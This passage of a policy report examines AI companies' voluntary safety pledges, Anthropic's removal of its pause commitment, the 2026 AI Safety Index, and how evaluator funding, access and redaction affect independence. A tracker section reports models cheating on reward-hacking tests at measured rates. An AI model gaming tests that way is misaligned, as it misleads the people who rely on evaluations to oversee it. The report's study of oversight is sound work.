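These figures measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company that guards its weights well has good reason not to explain how, and most of the commitments didn't require it to publish anything. Some signatories hardly develop models, so they had few weights to protect. The study also doesn't show whether the promises changed what companies did. OpenAI, for example, might have used external red teams anyway.

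The main finding is that, for many of the promises, the public couldn't tell whether companies had kept them. The White House hadn't arranged for anyone to monitor compliance, and the promises were often vaguely worded. Wang and colleagues suggest that within about six months, future signatories should publish a report on what they did to meet each commitment and what they changed as a result. That would raise the chance of detecting a broken promise, although the companies would still be reporting on themselves.

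### Late cards and short tests

A missing system card is much easier to detect. Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after launch, and xAI published one for Grok 4 the month after launch. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a card, on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model.

The White House promises leave a lot of room for this kind of explanation. The first seven signatories agreed to cover only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". On a literal reading, a company that launches a model only as good as its rivals' does not have to publish a report on it.

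Better detection wouldn't have prevented these cases, since anyone can see that a card is missing. The companies probably expected the criticism to hurt them less than a delay would. But Google and xAI eventually published their cards, and OpenAI gave an excuse. Major models were still expected to have a card, though the expectation of having it on launch day was weaker.

Companies can also reduce the burden of a norm by doing less of what it requires. In April 2025 METR complained of having relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 model. It had used only simple agent software and thought a longer effort might have brought out better performance. Other evaluators later had similar experiences, including SecureBio with Astra in 2026.

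Nobody has published a consistent record of how long outside testers get, so it isn't certain that the time has shrunk across the industry. But developers have a clear incentive to shorten it, because each extra week of testing may delay a launch, and they can mention an outside evaluation in a card whether it took four days or four months. Outside testing could therefore remain the norm even as the tests became less useful. The reporting standard AEF-1 would make this easier to notice if evaluators used it to disclose the access they had.

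### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's promise to pause was the most demanding that any of these companies made. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind.

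Anthropic removed this commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Those are the reasons Askell and colleagues would predict. A company with strong rivals loses more by pausing, and without regulation nothing forces those rivals to pause too. A company that stops alone may lose its lead to a less careful competitor, which could leave the public no safer. This is a serious defence of the change, but a pause pledge matters most when competition makes it hard to keep, and the original policy was meant for that situation.

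Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. Others asked why any rival would make a promise that Anthropic couldn't keep.

Anthropic announced the change publicly, so detection wasn't the problem here either. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) even exposes the company to more scrutiny in some respects, because it provides for regular risk reports with rules on redaction and external review. METR has since reviewed one of these reports critically. Outsiders can now learn more about the risks Anthropic takes, but they can no longer point to a rule that would require it to stop. They also have to keep track of changes to the policy, since Anthropic's list of versions shows three more revisions by the end of May.

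The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Some of the companies made their promises depend on what competitors do.

Conditional promises can be useful. In a repeated game, players often sustain cooperation by cooperating only as long as the others do, but someone has to cooperate first. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all said they could support slowing or pausing development. According to the institute, they would do so only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. No company offered to go first, and the proposals didn't define what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it ended.

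Companies still pause work sometimes, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face. But those pauses were limited and came after the harm, whereas the original pledges were meant to prevent it.

### What the 2026 AI Safety Index found

The index gives a broader view of which practices have lasted. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, from public sources and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded each company in six areas, covering 37 indicators, and the index averaged their grades. The table shows the overall grades from the two latest editions and the grades for two of the areas closest to outside evaluation.

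| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment, 2026 | Safety frameworks, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

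Four companies' grades fell and only Meta's rose. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the report as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. The grades alone are weak evidence for that, because the 2026 edition added two indicators, on major safety incidents and military use, which may have lowered some scores. The findings about specific pledges are stronger evidence than a fall from C+ to C.

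The publisher, the Future of Life Institute, also runs a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation, listed on the same page as its *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a statement on superintelligence that the institute lists as one of its own projects, and another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. These are two of 37 indicators, and the experts set the grades, but the institute chose the indicators.

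Even this critical publisher found that some practices had survived or spread. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller safety frameworks. The index credits OpenAI with strong external testing and Meta with paying for reports of flaws relevant to catastrophic risks. Later in the year, embedded evaluation spread from Anthropic to OpenAI, although OpenAI's November terms were narrower than its September pledge.

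Scrutiny that doesn't need developers' permission has also grown. In late 2026 the start-up Gray Swan launched a public tracker that compares models on 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of the tracker's tests for reward hacking, compared with 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, hopes that such comparisons will start a "race to the top". That could happen if customers prefer models that don't cheat, because companies that neglect the problem would then lose sales.

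Most of the practices that spread burden developers far less than a pause would. A developer can publish a framework, especially a vague one, without delaying a model. The index's reviewers found that even the more detailed frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who could halt a launch. For example, they wanted OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the company's safety advisers.

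Some signatories of the 2024 Seoul commitments hadn't met the basic promise to publish a framework. Z.ai, which signed as Zhipu AI, still had none when the index collected its evidence, more than a year after the deadline. The index also recommended that Mistral, another signatory, publish a full framework.

Legislation makes it harder to tell why the frameworks have survived. GovAI notes that policies like Anthropic's helped provide the basis for rules in California, New York and the European Union, so the voluntary norm lasted long enough for governments to turn part of it into law. But the index links the latest round of frameworks to approaching legal deadlines, so some companies may have been preparing for regulators rather than responding to one another. The index's evidence ends two months before the European Commission gained the power to fine developers. The next edition may show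 whether Mistral, which is based in France, does more under the threat of a fine than it did after signing a promise.

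## Whether evaluators can be independent of the companies they assess

Outside evaluators can make it harder for a company to break a norm unnoticed, but only if they look in the right places and report what they find. An evaluator may have reasons not to, even without bribes or threats. She may need the company's money, its permission to do more evaluations, or its consent to publish, and she or her colleagues may have worked there or hope to. Each of these can bias her findings even if everything she writes is true.

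### How each dependence can bias a finding

Money mostly affects how hard an evaluator looks for problems. Every evaluation involves choices on which reasonable people could differ, such as how many attempts to give a model or whether to spend another week on a strange result. An evaluator who needs the client's next fee may make several of these choices in the client's favour, and each would look defensible by itself.

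Evaluators who take no fee from a company may still want it to give them access again. Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." They probably wouldn't hide a serious danger, but they might leave out a criticism they can't fully prove, or choose a question the company doesn't mind them studying.

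If a company has to consent to publication, it can bias the published record by choosing which reports appear. Suppose a developer commissions ten evaluations, seven reassuring and three alarming, and blocks two of the alarming ones. Readers will see eight accurate reports, only one of them alarming, and will think 12.5% of the results were alarming when the real figure is 30%.

Evaluators who used to work for an AI company may still feel loyal to it, and some still own shares in it. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) note in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that some evaluators will come from AI companies and usually can't sell their equity for some time. A former employee may also consider the company's habits normal, or may have left on bad terms and judge it too harshly.

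Hoping for a job at a company can also make an evaluator less independent of it. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia studied credit-rating analysts who went to work for companies they had rated. Before moving, the analysts became more generous than other agencies toward their future employers, but not toward the other companies they rated. Because ratings depend partly on judgment, the analysts could do this without lying.

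### The trial in Gujarat

The best causal evidence on money comes from factory pollution. Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, requires many factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year. The factories chose the auditors and paid them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system on 473 factories over two years. They randomly chose about half the factories for the new system, which made four changes:

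1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, which was high enough to cover careful work.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements proved accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (roughly, soot and dust), but 59 per cent actually did. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report that a factory met a limit when it didn't.

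Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, averaged across pollutants, compared with the others. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of penalties from the regulator.

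The trial introduced central payment, random assignment and repeated measurements together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the effect. It also had advantages that AI evaluators lack. Pollution has an agreed limit, a second team can measure the same chimney soon after the first, and the regulator could close a factory. A second AI evaluator can repeat a test only if the developer provides access to the same model, and even then the two evaluators may reasonably disagree about what the result means.

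### Credit ratings before 2008

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists warned in the same Jefferson Public Radio story that AI audits could repeat the mistakes of the bond-rating business. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to buy these ratings, but in the 1970s the main American agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds.

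The agencies began charging issuers at different times, which made it possible to study the effect. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared ratings of the same bonds by Moody's, which already charged issuers, and Standard & Poor's, which began doing so in 1974. Before then, Moody's ratings were higher on average. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The study is fairly good evidence that the source of the money affected the ratings, though it wasn't a randomised trial.

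The problem grew much worse when banks began packaging home loans into complicated securities. A few banks brought the agencies a large share of this business. A bank could also ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the one whose opinion was most favourable. According to the official US inquiry into the financial crisis, Moody's gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities from 2000 to 2007. Agencies later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that Moody's had given this rating in 2006.

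Payment explains only part of this failure, because the agencies also used models that underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. But the two causes can reinforce each other. If clients choose the agency, the one with the most optimistic model gets more work, even if its staff all believe in the model.

AI developers could shop for evaluators in the same way. METR's time horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on which of three scoring rules it used. If evaluators competed for fees, a developer could hire one that sincerely preferred the lowest estimate.

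### Who pays AI evaluators

Donations fund METR, so it depends less on companies' money than rating agencies did. It secured about $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, CNBC reported. METR plans to spend the new money on risk assessments, incident investigations, tests of monitoring systems and research into whether AI is speeding up its own development, according to its *Updates*. The Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme, announced support for METR's work in 2024.

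METR may not yet have received all the money it has been promised. Donations can also bring in the industry's interests indirectly, for instance if a donor's wealth consists of shares in an AI company. METR still gets free use of models from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to its *Featured Research* page.

Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds industry-specific tests, announced a $40 million funding round in August and has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year, according to CNBC. Its investors presumably expect it to find paying customers. Anthropic, which pays Accenture directly, has said that in the long term funding for evaluators should come from pooled or government sources.

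The Gujarat trial and the history of credit ratings are therefore more relevant to Accenture than to METR. METR's $71 million in donations lets it turn down fees, but no donation can oblige a developer to give it access or let it publish.

### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

An evaluator that refuses a company's money can still depend on its consent, as METR did in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know how much Anthropic's use of AI was speeding up its AI research. If AI greatly speeds up the development of better AI, extreme and dangerous abilities could appear suddenly.

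METR's staff worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic showed them measurements from its training runs, the computing power it used for each type of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, forecasts for future models and its own analyses of the speed-up. METR's staff also interviewed the Anthropic employees responsible.

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

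METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On a simple reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, it would have risen to only about 1.2 without AI.

Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure in informal polls, estimating that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR also found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in that finding, and its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times.

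### What Anthropic removed, and why

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the public version, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz noted that the missing material included the analysis of bottlenecks.

METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and tell readers whether the findings depended on the redacted material. Its report includes a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to METR, this table and other notes in the report cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Some of the redacted evidence was hard to describe clearly without revealing it.

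In the spring, METR said that, except where noted, companies had removed nothing important from its industry report. In November, it said that Anthropic had removed a great deal. Because METR's statements change with the circumstances, even readers who can't see the evidence have more reason to believe them than a standard assurance. METR's Lucas Sato said the redactions to an earlier evaluation for OpenAI had no effect on METR's conclusions or tone.

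Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. He argued that this would worsen the risks METR is worried about.

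The argument is serious, since a cautious company should not disclose a method for speeding up AI research. But the same secrecy protects Anthropic's commercial lead. An outsider would have to see the removed evidence to judge how much of it was dangerous and how much was only commercially valuable.

### What readers can still check

Readers can check part of the headline figure against the scores of public models. According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at those models could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the same rate. The card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 had estimated an acceleration of about 1.7 times, and newer internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9. Readers have to trust the internal models' scores, along with METR's findings about computing power, the 80 per cent and the bottlenecks.

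The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's analysis covered three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. If Anthropic releases them, other people can further check METR's work by testing whether the models are as far above the old trend as its estimate implies. These tests would show how fast the models had improved, but not why.

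Six weeks earlier, METR's Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, had proposed a stricter standard in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She accepted that outside scientists generally have to trust evaluators not to lie. But she wanted them to see enough evidence to make the difficult judgments themselves, which would also let them tell which evaluators were rigorous and which were too friendly to the company. METR concedes that its November report doesn't meet this standard and that the public has to rely on METR's judgment far more than would be ideal.

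Still, the published report includes some criticism. METR said that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of that risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private version's leading indicators.

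METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Those criticisms are better evidence of METR's independence than the headline figure. Faster progress may please investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. The figure also supports Amodei's case that the industry needs to slow down, and McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. It is harder to see why Anthropic would want METR to say publicly that its August report had understated the acceleration.

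METR's right to publish depended on when each piece of work began. Anthropic could have vetoed a review of another part of the August report, on the risk of misaligned models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. METR's embedded team has the better terms that Anthropic announced in October. According to McCandlish, the work on acceleration began well before that arrangement and is separate from it. The embedded team's first major report will therefore better show what Anthropic is willing to let the public see.

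### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need company employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, and a company spokesperson told CNBC that the three had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators.

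Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to the dismissed employees and third parties. He feared OpenAI would cut corners on safety in private if staff were too frightened to talk to outsiders. OpenAI disputed the two men's account and said it was committed to embedding external assessors.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee who tells an evaluator about an unpublished test result may break a confidentiality policy, even if she thinks the evaluator needs to know. Neither side has published enough to establish what the three shared, with whom, or whether they could have raised it another way.

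The remaining employees may become more cautious whichever account is right. If they can't tell which conversations are allowed, many will avoid evaluators altogether. The evaluator then has to rely on the documents and people that managers choose for her, and she may never learn that she missed something.

### Comparing the remedies

In September 2026 more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators. The signatories included a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. Jefferson Public Radio reports that the signatories want developers to rely on evaluators who keep full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also suggested that each company admit several evaluation groups and give each one the same access as its own safety staff.

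Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has gone that far, because each gives different evaluators different access. The table compares the letter's requests with other proposals.

| Remedy | What it would improve | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| A pooled fund | No single company pays its own evaluator | Companies still control access and could stop contributing |
| Assignment by a third body | Companies can't choose the gentlest evaluator, or easily punish a harsh one | The body needs a way to make companies accept its choice |
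| Several evaluators with equal access | They can check one another's judgment | More people hold the company's secrets |
| Editorial control | Companies can't block or rewrite conclusions | A company may respond by showing evaluators less |
| Disclosure of interests | Readers know what might have influenced the evaluator | The interests remain |
| Protection for staff who talk | Evaluators hear what the documents leave out | Somebody has to decide which conversations are protected |

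Koivula and Tlaie have the most detailed plan for a pooled fund, in which each leading company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They calculated in 2025 that this would come to about $10 million to $50 million per company, similar to what large American companies pay for a financial audit. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and pay them.

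At that rate, two or three companies could match what METR raised in six months, and they would have to do so every year. The fund would still depend on the industry as a whole, so contributors who all disliked tough evaluators could press the nonprofit to choose milder ones. A government levy would be harder for them to influence. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators could come to depend on the companies for revenue and start "rubber-stamping stuff".

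Having a third body assign evaluators is closest to what worked in Gujarat, where the regulator later adopted random assignment statewide. It would make evaluators less dependent on companies for both money and repeat access, because their next job would no longer depend on pleasing the last company. California's November report recommends that the state consider such a system. But with so few qualified evaluators, a random draw might often pick an organisation that lacked the right skills or was already busy.

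Koivula and Tlaie also propose rotating evaluators after a set period, so that none becomes too close to one company. The drawback is that the field is new and evaluators are still learning how to assess companies. METR changed its mind about bottlenecks several times in 11 weeks as it got more detailed information, and a new team would have to go through the same process.

Giving several evaluators equal access would help most when a company has good reason to keep evidence secret. A second organisation could read METR's full report and tell the public whether it agreed, without revealing anything Anthropic had removed. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators, but they would no longer depend on a single team. The second organisation should have different donors and expertise from METR, or the two might have the same blind spots.

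Companies can reasonably object that each extra evaluator makes a leak more likely. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but before a developer shares secrets with an evaluator, it will want to know how well the evaluator protects them.

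Disclosing interests is easy, but it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more than when they kept it secret, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. Disclosure is more useful if readers can also examine the evidence, or if a large enough interest disqualifies an evaluator.

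Evaluators have begun to set rules for themselves. METR's staff contributed to the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, which deals partly with independence, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). A shared standard makes it easier for evaluators to refuse bad terms, because each can expect the others to refuse them too. A developer can still hire an evaluator outside the forum, so the standard will have more influence if customers or regulators ask whether an evaluator followed it.

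Protecting employees who speak to evaluators may be the simplest of these changes. An embedded evaluator has already agreed to keep the company's secrets, so an employee who confides in her is not leaking to the public. A developer could promise not to punish anyone for speaking privately to an approved evaluator and still review confidential details before publication. Koivula and Tlaie want evaluators to have a similar protected channel for reporting attempted interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate. OpenAI could adopt both measures without giving its assessors access to more documents.
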